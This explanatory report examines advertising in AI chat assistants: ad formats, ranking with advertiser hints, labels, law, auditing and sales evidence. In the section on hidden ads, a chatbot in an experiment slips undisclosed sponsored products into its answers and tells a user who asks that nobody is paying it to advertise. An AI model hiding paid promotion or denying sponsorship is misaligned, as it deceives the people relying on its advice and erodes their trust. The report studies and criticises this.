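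Meta's announcement gives no figure for how much the chats improve its ads. Meta already knows a lot about what people like, so someone who talks to its assistant about hiking may have been seeing ads for boots anyway. To measure the value of the chats, Meta would have to ignore them when choosing ads for a random group of users, then compare that group's purchases with those of other users.

### What advertisers tell ChatGPT

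Advertisers on ChatGPT can't write different ads for different personality types, such as anxious or outgoing people, and target them by type. They can supply context hints, which are short descriptions of what they offer, who might want it and when. ChatGPT compares these hints, which users never see, and the ad card with the conversation when it ranks ads for the auction. For example, a meal-kit company might mention people trying to build muscle so that ads for its high-protein meals can appear when someone asks about exercise.

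In *CHO-BENCH*, Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026) tested whether such hints improve an ad's position. They couldn't use OpenAI's own system, so they built rankers from other models. Each ranker sorted the same set of ads twice, once with hints for one target ad and once without.

Hints moved the target up by 0.56 to 1.16 places on average, depending on the type of hint and the set of ads. They also raised by 5.4 to 14.4 percentage points the share of targets that came first. In the set of shopping requests, that share was about 12% without hints and about 26% with them.

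Hints describing customers, such as people who exercise regularly, moved an ad up only 0.06 of a place more than hints describing the product. The number of hints mattered more. In one test, three hints moved an ad up 1.27 places and a hundred moved it up 3.16. The ranker in that test scored an ad partly on whichever hint fitted the conversation best, so each extra hint gave the ad another chance of a good match.

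These gains would shrink if everyone wrote hints, since only one ad can come first and the rival ads in the benchmark had none. Zhang and colleagues also measured positions, not sales, and didn't independently check whether the promoted ads were relevant. The benchmark does show that hints in ChatGPT's system help decide which product someone sees, without changing the ad's text.

### Which kind the evidence supports

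The number of extra buyers an ad produces per person who sees it is roughly

$$\text{extra buyers} = p_0 \times L$$

where $p_0$ is the share who would have bought without the ad and $L$ is the lift as a percentage of that share. Choosing the product mostly changes $p_0$, while wording and adaptation change $L$.

In the earlier rain-jacket example, a 5% lift produced 50 extra buyers per 10,000 people because $p_0$ was 10%. In a typical Facebook audience, $p_0$ is about 0.4%. To gain as many extra buyers there through better wording alone, Corvane would need a 125% lift, which is far larger than any study of tailored wording has found.

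The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of choosing a relevant product, because lift may be smaller among people who are about to buy anyway, as eBay found with its regular customers. None of the experiments covered here randomly varied a chat ad's relevance and counted sales. Still, the case is strongest for choosing a relevant product, plausible for adapting to objections when a chatbot actively promotes products, and weakest for personality targeting.

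The most useful thing a chat reveals is what someone wants to buy, and Meta's hiking boots example shows that a company can use that information to sell an ordinary banner ad. This weakens the argument that chat ads persuade better because the assistant knows the user.

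## Whether trust in the assistant survives labels and paid influence

The strong claim that any ad in a chat outsells a banner also assumes that people extend some of their trust in the assistant to the ad. Experiments so far have tested ads inside answers, which people seem to trust as long as they don't realize somebody paid for them. They haven't tested whether this trust extends to an ad card below an answer.

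### Hidden and labelled ads in the same chatbot

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *Ads that Talk Back*, reports the main experiment. The researchers recruited 179 Americans on Prolific and told them the study was about a chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group saw no ads, another got answers with ads hidden in them, and a third got the same kind of ads with a label. About half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5.

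The ad system guessed each person's interests and personality from the chat, picked one of ten products that suited the topic, and had the model work it subtly into the reply. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. Products came up about eight times per conversation. This kind of advertising is somewhere between product placement and active promotion.

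The label was a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Clicking it opened a window that showed the advertised products and the system's profile of the user.

About half of the people in the labelled group didn't notice the link, and no more than four clicked it. In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% noticed products or brands, but many didn't realize they were advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot had named Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

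Among people using GPT-4o, those who got hidden ads rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who got no ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. The version with labelled ads scored lower than the one with hidden ads on every scale, but higher than the one without ads on credibility and helpfulness. People viewed the advertised products most favourably when they used GPT-4o with hidden ads, though this result comes from only 15 people.

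Taken at face value, these results suggest that a product gains from the assistant's credibility when it looks like the assistant's own suggestion, and that a label removes part of the gain. But each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 people. By the formula used earlier for display trials, groups of that size can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, a commentary for an FTC conference, also called the sample relatively small, though not by the standards of the field, and said that some of the null results might reflect a lack of statistical power. He also asked whether the same experiment with sponsored search results would turn out differently, which matters here because the study did not compare the chatbot with any other ad format. Holtz disclosed that he works part-time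 for OpenAI as a paid visiting researcher.

The study also didn't measure sales. Only seven people clicked any link in a reply. Twenty-one said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but that count includes people who saw no ads, and the suggestions included things like baking tips and a meal plan.

Of the 179 participants, 120 said they tended to trust the chatbot, and 22 said that the ads and product mentions had lowered their trust. Participants criticized the ads as manipulative and intrusive, but mostly after the questionnaire had raised the subject of advertising. Hidden ads may therefore reduce trust in a company only slightly until somebody exposes them. A half-hour session can't show how many users would leave at that point.

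About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads, and many wanted it to remove them. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. That person later complained that "it LIED to me". Asking an assistant whether it has a sponsor is therefore a poor check unless the company has made sure it answers truthfully.

### Whether the ads made the answers worse

The reported loss in the chatbot's performance has grown with each account. Tang and colleagues first reported a loss of roughly 2% on certain tests, and the conference slides for *Ads that Talk Back* gave 2% to 3%. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) gave 3% to 4% on many tasks.

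The evidence in the first version was slight. Across six standard tests, the model's score fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points when it had instructions to serve ads. It rose on two of the tests, reading comprehension and graduate-level science. The largest drops were 2.4 points on general knowledge (about six of 250 questions) and 2.6 points on coding (about four of 164). The result was clearer on a seventh test, in which another language model rated the chatbot's answers to open-ended requests and scored the version with ads lower in every category.

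None of this measures the loss that matters most to a shopper, which is not being shown the most suitable product. An assistant can solve every maths problem correctly and still leave out the jacket that would have suited the cyclist best.

### Persuasion knowledge and older labels

Marketing researchers usually explain why a label should help with a theory that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In their theory, people build up "persuasion knowledge" over their lives, a set of beliefs about what sellers want and how they try to get it. Once people recognize a message as an attempt to sell, they interpret it differently. For example, they take "That jacket looks great on you" as a compliment from a friend but as a sales tactic from a shop assistant.

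People don't always use this knowledge. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people whose minds were occupied were less likely to suspect a salesperson's motives, unless the motives were obvious. Someone trying to finish a cover letter with a chatbot's help is similarly occupied, which may be one reason so few people in the Michigan study recognized the ads.

For a label to work, the cyclist has to notice it, understand that it means advertising, and apply it to the right part of the message. Labels on native ads often failed at the first two steps. In an experiment Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans published in 2016, fewer than one in ten people recognized a labelled sponsored article on a news page as advertising. More people recognized it when the label used a plain word such as "advertising" and when the label appeared in the middle of the text instead of at the top.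 People who recognized the article as an ad had a lower opinion of it.

That gives sellers a reason to prefer faint labels. ChatGPT's first ads appeared in boxes with shaded backgrounds, according to AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT’s Endless Ad Iterations; YouTube Affiliates With AliExpress*. Later versions dropped the shading and the prominent "Sponsored" wording, and by October 2026 one version also had no box and looked more like an ordinary reply. AdExchanger considers such changes normal, since Google and Bing also keep changing how their ads look, probably because users learn to ignore each design. But every change it describes made the ads harder to tell from answers.

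Labels had no clear effect in the bookshop experiment, apparently because people saw them but still took the chatbot's advice as honest.

A label can also affect clicks and purchases in opposite ways. Holtz discusses a long randomized trial by Choi and colleagues on an Asian car sales website. Telling shoppers that AI had written a summary of reviews increased their interest early on but reduced purchases later. The label disclosed authorship rather than payment, and Holtz doubts that the pattern is general because the trial compared many versions at once. The result is still a good reason to measure purchases before deciding that a label does nothing or does harm.

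### Where people will accept an ad

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *LLMAdBench* how labeling an ad changes where readers want it to appear. In 258 conversations, they kept the answer and the advertised product the same and put the ad in one of four positions. Readers then compared two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. The 18,576 judgments come from only 3,096 comparisons, each counted once per question.

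The scores below summarize overall preference. They add up to 1 in each column, so a position that readers neither liked nor disliked would score 0.25.

| Position of the ad | No label | Labelled "Sponsored" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Readers preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer, where it blended in, but a labelled ad after the answer. The preference for labelled ads was mild. Leaving ties aside, readers would choose a labelled ad after the answer over one late in it about 59% of the time (the first ad's score divided by the sum of both scores, 0.364 ÷ 0.616).

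Readers also said that if they had to click an ad, they would be most likely to click a labelled one after the answer. The position users like best for labelled ads may therefore also suit advertisers, which weakens the commercial case for moving those ads into the text. For hidden ads, the interests of users and advertisers differed, since readers preferred the late position but were more likely to click an ad at the end.

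These clicks were hypothetical. The benchmark also compares positions only with one another, so it can't show whether people would prefer no ad or whether they trust a labelled ad less than a hidden one.

### What a label leaves out

When an assistant recommends the Corvane jacket to the cyclist, how much she should believe it depends on how often it would have done so anyway. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Corvane is the best jacket for her. An assistant that nobody has paid recommends it 80% of the time if it is the best, and 10% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is the best, given that the assistant recommends it, is

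$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 77\%$$

Now suppose that Corvane's payment sometimes overrides the assistant's judgment, so that it recommends the jacket regardless.

| How often payment decides the recommendation | Chance that Corvane is the best jacket |
|---|---|
| Never | 77% |
| One time in five | 56% |
| Half the time | 41% |
| Always | 30% |

In the last row the recommendation gives her no information, since she would have put the chance at 30% without it. She can learn from a "Sponsored" label that she may not be in the first row, but not which row she is in. So she can't work out from the label how much to discount the recommendation, and if she guesses, she may well discount it too little.

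The second row also shows how hidden ads could reduce trust in the assistant. If the cyclist learns that payment secretly decides one recommendation in five, her confidence in every recommendation should fall from 77% to 56%, including the four that nobody paid for. Reliable labels would prevent this by letting her ignore the paid recommendation and trust the rest as much as before. A company that wants people to keep relying on its assistant therefore has its own reason to label ads properly, though hiding them reduces trust only if people find out.

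Experiments on human advisers suggest that people discount advice too little even when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose their interest, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. Disclosure presumably doesn't make a model exaggerate more, but people reading its advice also have to judge how much to discount it.

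The calculation covers only which product the assistant recommends. Payment can also slant how the assistant describes the alternatives, as it did in the bookshop, and a label on the sponsored product doesn't correct that.

A card that is truly separate from the answer doesn't have this problem, so a label that she notices is enough.

### The legal duty to identify ads

US law bans deceptive ad formats but doesn't require labels on obvious ads. A paid recommendation that looks like the assistant's own advice does need a label. Tang and Shin describe labels as mandatory under FTC regulations, which is roughly right for the ads in their study but too broad for ads in general.

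In 2013, FTC staff wrote to search companies that people should be able to tell paid results from unpaid ones in any form of search. If a voice assistant reads the results aloud, the disclosure should be audible too. The letters are guidance, so the FTC would still have to show that a particular ad was deceptive. The FTC expects people to be able to notice and understand a disclosure. Tang and colleagues modelled their label on Google's search ads, and if half of users miss such a label in a chat, a company that copies the design may not be meeting its duty.

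EU consumer law is more specific. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from passing off paid promotion as editorial content. A 2019 amendment also bans showing search results without disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. This second ban fits paid placement in an assistant's recommendations almost exactly, if those recommendations count as search results.

Under Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must mark each ad as an ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give the main reasons why the user is seeing it. But on 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which is a separate category in the law. Article 26 refers only to platforms, so the designation doesn't clearly subject ChatGPT to these requirements.

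The designation mainly affects what outsiders can find out. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to cover advertising in its assessment of ChatGPT's risks, undergo independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. The law also requires OpenAI to publish a searchable archive showing each ad's content, who paid for it, the main targeting criteria, and how many people it reached. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, as EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* notes.

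Two uncertainties could limit how useful this is. The first is whether the duties cover chats without a web search, since the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many chats involve no search, but they think the duties could still cover them because the chat function may count as a system related to the search engine. The second is whether the archive must include every version of an ad or only the advertiser's original, since OpenAI can now rewrite an ad's headline to suit a conversation.

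### Comparing the remedies

Labels are the cheapest remedy, and companies could improve them. Tang and colleagues suggest letting people ask the chatbot why they are seeing an ad, control how often ads appear, and see which parts of a reply a sponsor has influenced. The last idea goes beyond marking a product, but in the bookshop it would have meant highlighting nearly everything, including the descriptions of the unsponsored books.

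Telling people what instructions a chatbot has been given may reduce its influence more than a "Sponsored" label does. In the British political experiment, disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions roughly halved its effect. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop study had no effect that large, although the two studies measured different things.

Users can counter some of the influence themselves, for instance with the prompts that cancelled most of the steering in the flight-booking tests. Tang and Shin advise people to look for disclosures, sudden changes of tone and little-known brands. The advice about brands is unreliable because it would make the cyclist suspicious of an honest recommendation for a small company like Corvane and reassure the participant who trusted the mentions of LinkedIn and Coursera.

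Separating the system that sells from the one that answers addresses the cause of the problem. OpenAI says ChatGPT already works this way, but users cannot check this. Francesco Salvi, who led the bookshop experiment, told Swissinfo in *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything* that it is hard to trust a chatbot without both structural separation and outside auditors who can inspect the model.

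Auditors could start by reading the system prompt. An instruction to favour Corvane would be strong evidence of bias, but its absence would prove little, because a company can also train a model to favour a sponsor. The prompt's wording can mislead auditors too, since it made little difference to the recommendations in the flight-booking tests.

Auditing what the model does is more informative. The auditor would send the same request many times to the commercial version and to a version without commercial influence, then compare how often each recommends Corvane. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as this difference. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the auditor would need about 700 replies from each version, which would take hours to collect and require no human participants.

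A user could learn almost nothing about paid influence from a single reply, because answers vary even when nobody has paid. When the Swiss Foundation for Consumer Protection asked ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy and told them to justify the choice transparently, the two gave very different answers, and some of the recommended laptops didn't exist.

Faint praise is harder to audit than recommendations because someone has to judge the tone, and language models aren't yet dependable judges. Ai and colleagues had eight models compare two versions of an ad placement, then swapped their order, and the models gave inconsistent answers 31% of the time on average. An audit of tone would need human readers. Any such audit also needs the version without commercial influence, which only the company can supply. The DSA's independent audits could give regulators in Europe a way to request it, but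 US law has no equivalent for ads in assistants.

Audits will matter more if assistants begin to shop without supervision. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* describes a ChatGPT assistant, called a dot, that acts without being asked and can make purchases. OpenAI says that it doesn't use information from a person's dot to target ads and is focusing first on the unpaid service. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst, expects companies to start aiming ads at such agents from 2027, and thinks OpenAI should have to disclose the incentives behind any ad an agent sees. But if a dot buys the cyclist's jacket for her, she may not read that disclosure until the jacket arrives. An audit that compares the dot's purchases with and without a sponsor would work even if she never read the disclosure.

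## Ads in live assistants and what they have earned

In the most detailed sales data so far, visits to online shops from ChatGPT ads brought in about a third as much revenue as visits from Google search ads. This is a poor result for advertisers, but it doesn't show whether conversational ads persuade better than banners, because the ads were cards below the answer, the comparison was with search ads, and nobody measured lift (the change the ads caused).

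### What companies have sold since 2023

| Start | Assistant | What advertisers could buy |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft's Bing Chat, now Copilot | Labelled links with the answer |
| October 2024 | Google's AI Overviews | Labelled search and shopping ads around the summary |
| Late 2024 | Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant | Ads for products alongside the reply |
| November 2024 | Perplexity | Sponsored follow-up questions |
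| 2025 | Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant | Sponsored prompts |
| February 2026 | ChatGPT | A labelled card below the answer |

Perplexity's format, since withdrawn, was the most conversational of these. A brand paid for a suggested question, and if someone clicked on it, Perplexity's own model wrote the answer. Sponsored prompts in shopping assistants work similarly. The advertiser chooses the subject of the next answer but doesn't write it, so the format falls somewhere between a separate ad and a placed item.

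Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, his company's chatbot. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei had found no official documentation of paid ads in Grok.

Advertisers on ChatGPT initially paid about $60 per thousand views, roughly three times Meta's price, and had to commit at least $200,000, according to Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search*. The first buyers included Target, Ford and Adobe. AdExchanger reported that OpenAI also approached several clients of Adthena, which monitors search ads, but most declined because of the cost and the lack of earlier data. Prices soon fell to between $15 and $40 per thousand views, according to The Keyword. In May 2026 OpenAI opened a self-serve system, dropped the minimum and let advertisers bid per click.

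After the US launch on 9 February, OpenAI added Australia, Canada and New Zealand in April, the UK, Japan and South Korea in June, Brazil and Mexico in August, and the EU on 24 August. By early November the ads ran in 89 countries.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

The orchestrator turns the conversation into search queries, and the system scores the matching ads and holds an auction that weighs each ad's relevance alongside its bid. Past chats and past interactions with ads also affect the choice, according to OpenAI's February announcement, quoted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026). Search Engine Journal notes that even the winning ad may never appear.

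To pick a winner, the system has to compare bids per click with bids per thousand views. Search ad systems usually multiply a bid per click by the predicted click-through rate. OpenAI's formula may differ, but the sums below show how such an auction works for three ads that match the cyclist's conversation.

| Advertiser | Bid | Predicted click-through rate | Value per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
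| Corvane | $4 per click | 1.5% | $60 |
| A large sports shop | $6 per click | 0.8% | $48 |
| A bicycle insurer | $30 per thousand views | Not needed | $30 |

Corvane wins with a lower bid than the sports shop because its ad fits the conversation better and should get more clicks. In many search auctions, the winner pays only enough to stay ahead of the next bidder. Corvane expects 15 clicks per thousand views, so it would pay $48 ÷ 15, or $3.20 per click.

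Late in 2026, OpenAI also began letting advertisers set the price they wanted to pay for a purchase or another outcome. If Corvane will pay $40 per purchase and the system predicts that 1% of clicks will lead to one, Corvane can afford 40 cents per click. At a predicted 0.37%, that falls to about 15 cents. Bidding this way leaves advertisers less exposed to clicks that don't lead to sales, provided the predictions are accurate.

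### Who sees the ads, and when

The share of users who see ads has grown. In March 2026, fewer than 20% of eligible US users saw an ad on a given day, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026). Similarweb and the marketing company Graphite later estimated that 43.4% of eligible users in the US and 27.8% in Mexico see ads, according to Medianews' *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu*. It's unclear whether the later estimates are daily shares, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

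Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses to prompts in 12 categories. The rate was lowest for prompts about games, at 6.7%. The overall rate depends on which prompts a company chooses to test.

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published in August 2026, was the first academic study of ads in ChatGPT. They built 91 simulated accounts and recorded the ads each account saw. The accounts representing people with lower incomes were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. ChatGPT already shows ads only to people on the cheaper tiers, so this would add to the difference between richer and poorer users. But because the accounts were simulated, the result may not hold for real people's conversations.

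Those accounts mostly saw ads for consumer goods, but Similarweb found that eight of the ten most-viewed advertisers sold business software or productivity tools. Medianews cites estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that shopping's share of US spending on ChatGPT ads fell from 38% in April to 20% in September, while financial services' share rose from 2% to 13%.

Ads often appear late in a conversation. In Similarweb's data, the typical ad from a leading advertiser appeared at the seventh or eighth turn in May and between the 14th and 22nd in early June. Similarweb infers that ads reach people who have already compared their options. That timing could help a brand that wants to be the final choice, but some users may have already made up their minds by the 15th turn.

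It isn't clear how often the ads are off topic. Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that triggered ads in ChatGPT would not have triggered a Google Shopping ad. But Google Shopping shows products from shops, and many of ChatGPT's biggest advertisers sell software, so the figure may not be a sign of poor matching or of a large new market. Similarweb also classed 41% of the moments when ads appeared as pure research, with no sign that the person wanted to buy.

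Advertisers' complaints are more direct evidence of bad matches. An agency told Search Engine Journal that ChatGPT ads brought a bankruptcy lawyer up to 20 enquiries a month at a low cost each. After two months, none had led to a paying client because they were about kinds of cases the lawyer didn't want.

### What the companies claim

The most prominent figure for OpenAI's ads is their revenue, which reached an annual rate of $100 million within six weeks of launch and $1 billion by the end of August. An annual rate projects recent revenue over a year, so $1 billion means about $83 million a month. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $63.35 billion from search and related products in the third quarter, about 250 times what OpenAI's ads would earn in a quarter at the $1 billion rate.

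Revenue shows that companies are buying the ads, but not that the ads work. An advertiser that tries the ads, finds that they don't sell and leaves has still added to OpenAI's revenue. More than 100,000 advertisers have run ads in ChatGPT. If all of them were still spending, $1 billion would average about $10,000 a year each, which is consistent with many small tests.

OpenAI has also publicized individual successes:

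- An online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days.
- Jotform, which sells software for online forms, paid about 30% less per sign-up than with paid search.
- Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, found that 10% to 20% more of the people who started a free trial went on to pay than its historical average for paid advertising.

None of these results measures lift, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Jotform's figure comes from one month of the company's own data, without the underlying costs, and many sign-ups never lead to sales. According to OpenAI's FAQ, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT ads don't yet have performance benchmarks across advertisers or industries.

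Microsoft told advertisers in 2025 that ads in Copilot had 73% higher click-through rates and 16% higher conversion rates than ads in traditional search. Together, those figures would mean about twice as many conversions per view (1.73 × 1.16 = 2.0). They come from Microsoft's own data and don't show whether Copilot's ads persuaded people or reached people who were closer to buying.

Amazon's best-known claim about Rufus has the same weakness. Amazon said in October 2025 that customers who used the assistant were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. People who ask about a product are probably more interested in it than people who don't, so many of them might have bought it without Rufus. The claim is also about the assistant rather than its ads.

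Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors in October 2026 that lower revenue from AI Mode was one reason for slower growth in search, Search Engine Journal reports. He gave no figure. AI Mode might earn less because it shows fewer ads or because each ad earns less, so his remark doesn't show whether its ads are less persuasive.

### Clicks and attention

In data from user panels, the click-through rate of ChatGPT ads was about 0.73% in the US and above 1% in four other countries. The US rate is about seven times that of banner ads, which get roughly one click per thousand views, but well below that of search ads, which commonly get a few clicks per hundred. The marketing agency Workshop Digital also had a lower rate on ChatGPT (1.1%) than on Google (5.2%) in its own campaigns.

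The higher rate than a banner's may only mean that the people who saw the ads were already interested.

The Berlin research company eye square compared ChatGPT's cards with social media ads more directly. In June 2026 it tracked the eye movements of 400 Americans aged 18 to 49 while they viewed ads for Apple or Colgate, then questioned them. Medienmanager's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) reports the results.

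| Format | Noticed the ad | Recalled it without prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Google search ad | 83% | 67% |
| ChatGPT card | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT carousel (several items side by side) | 76% | 53% |
| Instagram feed ad | 60% | 27% |

People seem to look at the card rather than skip it. On average, they looked at the ordinary card for about six of the 29 seconds it was on screen, and at the Instagram ad for less than two of its four seconds. The card's advantage seems to come from staying on screen while people read the answer, since they looked at it for only about a fifth of the time it was visible, compared with up to half for Instagram.

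Better recall could make each view more valuable, but ChatGPT's ads cost about three times as much as Meta's at launch, and people recalled them only twice as often. The test didn't measure purchases, and Apple and Colgate are so familiar that people learn little from an ad for either. It also compared search and social formats, not web page banners.

### What advertisers report

Adthena collected results from 30 large brands between July and September 2026. It reported that 52% struggled to recover what they had spent, 26% matched or beat their results on Google, and 22% had mixed results. Those percentages can't come from 30 brands counted once each, because 15 brands would be 50% and 16 would be 53%, but they would fit 27 brands split 14, 7 and 6. With so few brands, two or three different answers would change the overall result, and Adthena gives little detail on how each brand measured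 its returns.

Three agencies have published their costs:

| Campaign | ChatGPT cost per click | Google search cost per click | Result on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| StubGroup, for a client that sells compliance services | $0.76 | $10.46 | Leads at $92, against $158 on Google |
| Workshop Digital, for itself | $3.14 | $6.76 | No qualified leads, against two on Google |
| Brafton, for itself | $5.80 | No campaign of its own to compare | One form submission from 263 clicks |

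StubGroup's client paid about 40% less for each lead (a possible customer who gets in touch) than it did on Google, but StubGroup says that Google currently looks cheaper per customer. Leads from Google have so far been more likely to become customers, which makes Google cheaper per customer if they are more than 1.7 times as likely to do so.

StubGroup and Brafton both sell help with ChatGPT ads, so neither has an obvious reason to make the ads look bad. Brafton's director of paid media, Zach Shah, said the ads are "priced like search, but seem to behave like paid social." That reading of the numbers is plausible, but Brafton reached it after one campaign with a single ad.

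### Sales from ChatGPT ads and search ads

Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management have much better sales data. Their working paper, *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?* (October 2026), draws on nearly 10 billion visits to online shops. Grips Intelligence, an e-commerce data company, provided the shops' Google Analytics records for free. Kaiser advises Grips, used to work there and has received virtual shares in it, but the paper says the company had no role in the research.

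Kaiser and Schulze studied paid ads using data from 102 advertisers with full sales records up to 22 August 2026. They attributed each visit to the link the person had clicked to reach the shop.

| US traffic | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Visits that ended in a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per purchase, from the two rows above | About $240 | About $210 |

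The last row suggests that the gap comes from how many people bought, not how much each buyer spent. Kaiser and Schulze found that the differences in conversion and revenue remained when they compared visits to the same website in the same week on the same type of device. Of the 87 advertisers that bought both kinds of ad in the US, 84 earned less per visit from ChatGPT.

Of those 87 advertisers, 14 made all 570 sales from ChatGPT ads, and the other 73 made none. Across the full group of 102, one advertiser accounted for 66% of purchases, and without it, ChatGPT's ads look even worse compared with search.

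A lack of sales may mean little for a single advertiser. The 73 advertisers without sales averaged 257 visits each, and at a conversion rate of 0.37%, about four in ten advertisers with that many visits would make no sales by chance. Together, though, they had 18,726 visits and could have expected about 69 purchases at that rate, or 219 at the rate for search ads.

Some of those visits may have been automated. OpenAI sends programs to check the pages that ads link to, and analytics software can count them as visitors who clicked. This would lower the conversion rate most for advertisers with little traffic. About a fifth of the sites sold services, software, education or finance, where a "transaction" could be a booking or a sign-up, so the pooled rates mix different kinds of outcome.

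### What a ChatGPT click is worth

Kaiser and Schulze then calculated a parity price, the cost per click at which ChatGPT ads would bring in as much revenue per dollar as search ads. They had Google's charges for 16 accounts with mostly US traffic, where the median click cost $0.72. At the parity price $p$, the two returns are equal:

$$\frac{0.89}{p} = \frac{2.45}{0.72} \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.72 \times \frac{0.89}{2.45} \approx \$0.26$$

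Estimates ranged from $0.05 to $0.57 across repeated random samples of the advertisers, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. The range is wide because one advertiser brought in 76% of the US revenue from ChatGPT ads, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes that advertiser.

The largest publicly known account paid $1.72 per click, more than six times the parity price and three times the top of the range. Kaiser and Schulze consider this conservative because it is towards the low end of what practitioners report. The headline claim that Google's ads give 6.6 times better value for money, as in PRLeap's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), comes from the $1.72 figure. It compares $3.40 of revenue per dollar spent on search with $0.52 per dollar spent on ChatGPT.

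The $0.52 is much less certain than the $0.89 because it depends on what a click costs:

| Price of a ChatGPT click | Revenue per dollar, at $0.89 per visit |
|---|---|
| $0.26, the parity price | $3.40 |
| $0.76, StubGroup's client | $1.17 |
| $1.72, the large account | $0.52 |
| $3.14, Workshop Digital | $0.28 |

The $1.72 cost per click comes from an account that spent about $60,000 over 15 days through an agency called Opascope. It earned $1.49 for every dollar spent, which implies about $2.56 per click, far more than the $0.89 average per visit. Combining its cost per click with other advertisers' revenue therefore makes ChatGPT's ads look worse than they were for that account. The account wasn't typical, though, because Opascope had expanded campaigns that already looked promising.

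The search price has a similar problem, because the 16 accounts weren't matched with the shops whose revenue was measured. An advertiser can avoid both problems by using its own figures. If its visits from ChatGPT earn 36% as much as its visits from search, as they did on average here, a ChatGPT click is worth 36% of what the advertiser pays Google per click.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Search Engine Journal that the study covers an earlier period of the ads and extrapolates from a small sample, and both points are fair. OpenAI has since added bidding options that should reduce spending on clicks that don't lead to sales, but it hasn't published comparable figures showing that the gap has closed.

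### Why search ads may look better than they are

Kaiser and Schulze call their comparison descriptive, not causal. The advertisers chose to buy ChatGPT ads, and nobody randomly decided who saw them.

Search ads also get credit for customers who would have come anyway. When someone types a shop's name into Google, clicks the paid link and buys something, the ad is credited with the sale, even though eBay's experiments showed that such ads can add no sales. People who click an ad in ChatGPT are probably less likely to have been looking for that shop already. The conversion rate for ChatGPT ads was only 32% of the rate for search ads (0.37% against 1.17%). ChatGPT ads would still have caused more purchases per visit if everyone who bought after clicking one would not have bought otherwise, and more than 68% of those who bought after clicking a search ad would have bought anyway. Those assumptions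 are extreme, but only a lift test could rule them out.

The data also miss people who see a ChatGPT ad and buy later through another route. Kaiser and Schulze looked for signs of this by checking whether advertisers got more visits from other sources around the time their ChatGPT ads began, compared with similar sites that hadn't bought any. They found no increase, but the test could have detected only a large one.

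### Comparisons with social ads and banners

*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, an earlier paper by Kaiser and Schulze in *Marketing Science*, compares visits to online shops from ChatGPT's free links with visits from other sources, including paid social media and search ads. It covers 973 shops between August 2024 and July 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. After adjustment for differences between websites, devices and months, people who came from paid social ads were 53% less likely to buy than people who came from ChatGPT, and those from paid search were about 45% more likely.

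Dividing that paper's total revenue by its total visits gives a rough yardstick for ChatGPT's ads:

| Source of the visit | Revenue per visit | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Paid social | $0.43 | 973 shops worldwide, February to August 2025 |
| ChatGPT ad | $0.89 | 102 advertisers' US traffic, to August 2026 |
| Free link in ChatGPT | $1.47 | 973 shops worldwide, February to August 2025 |
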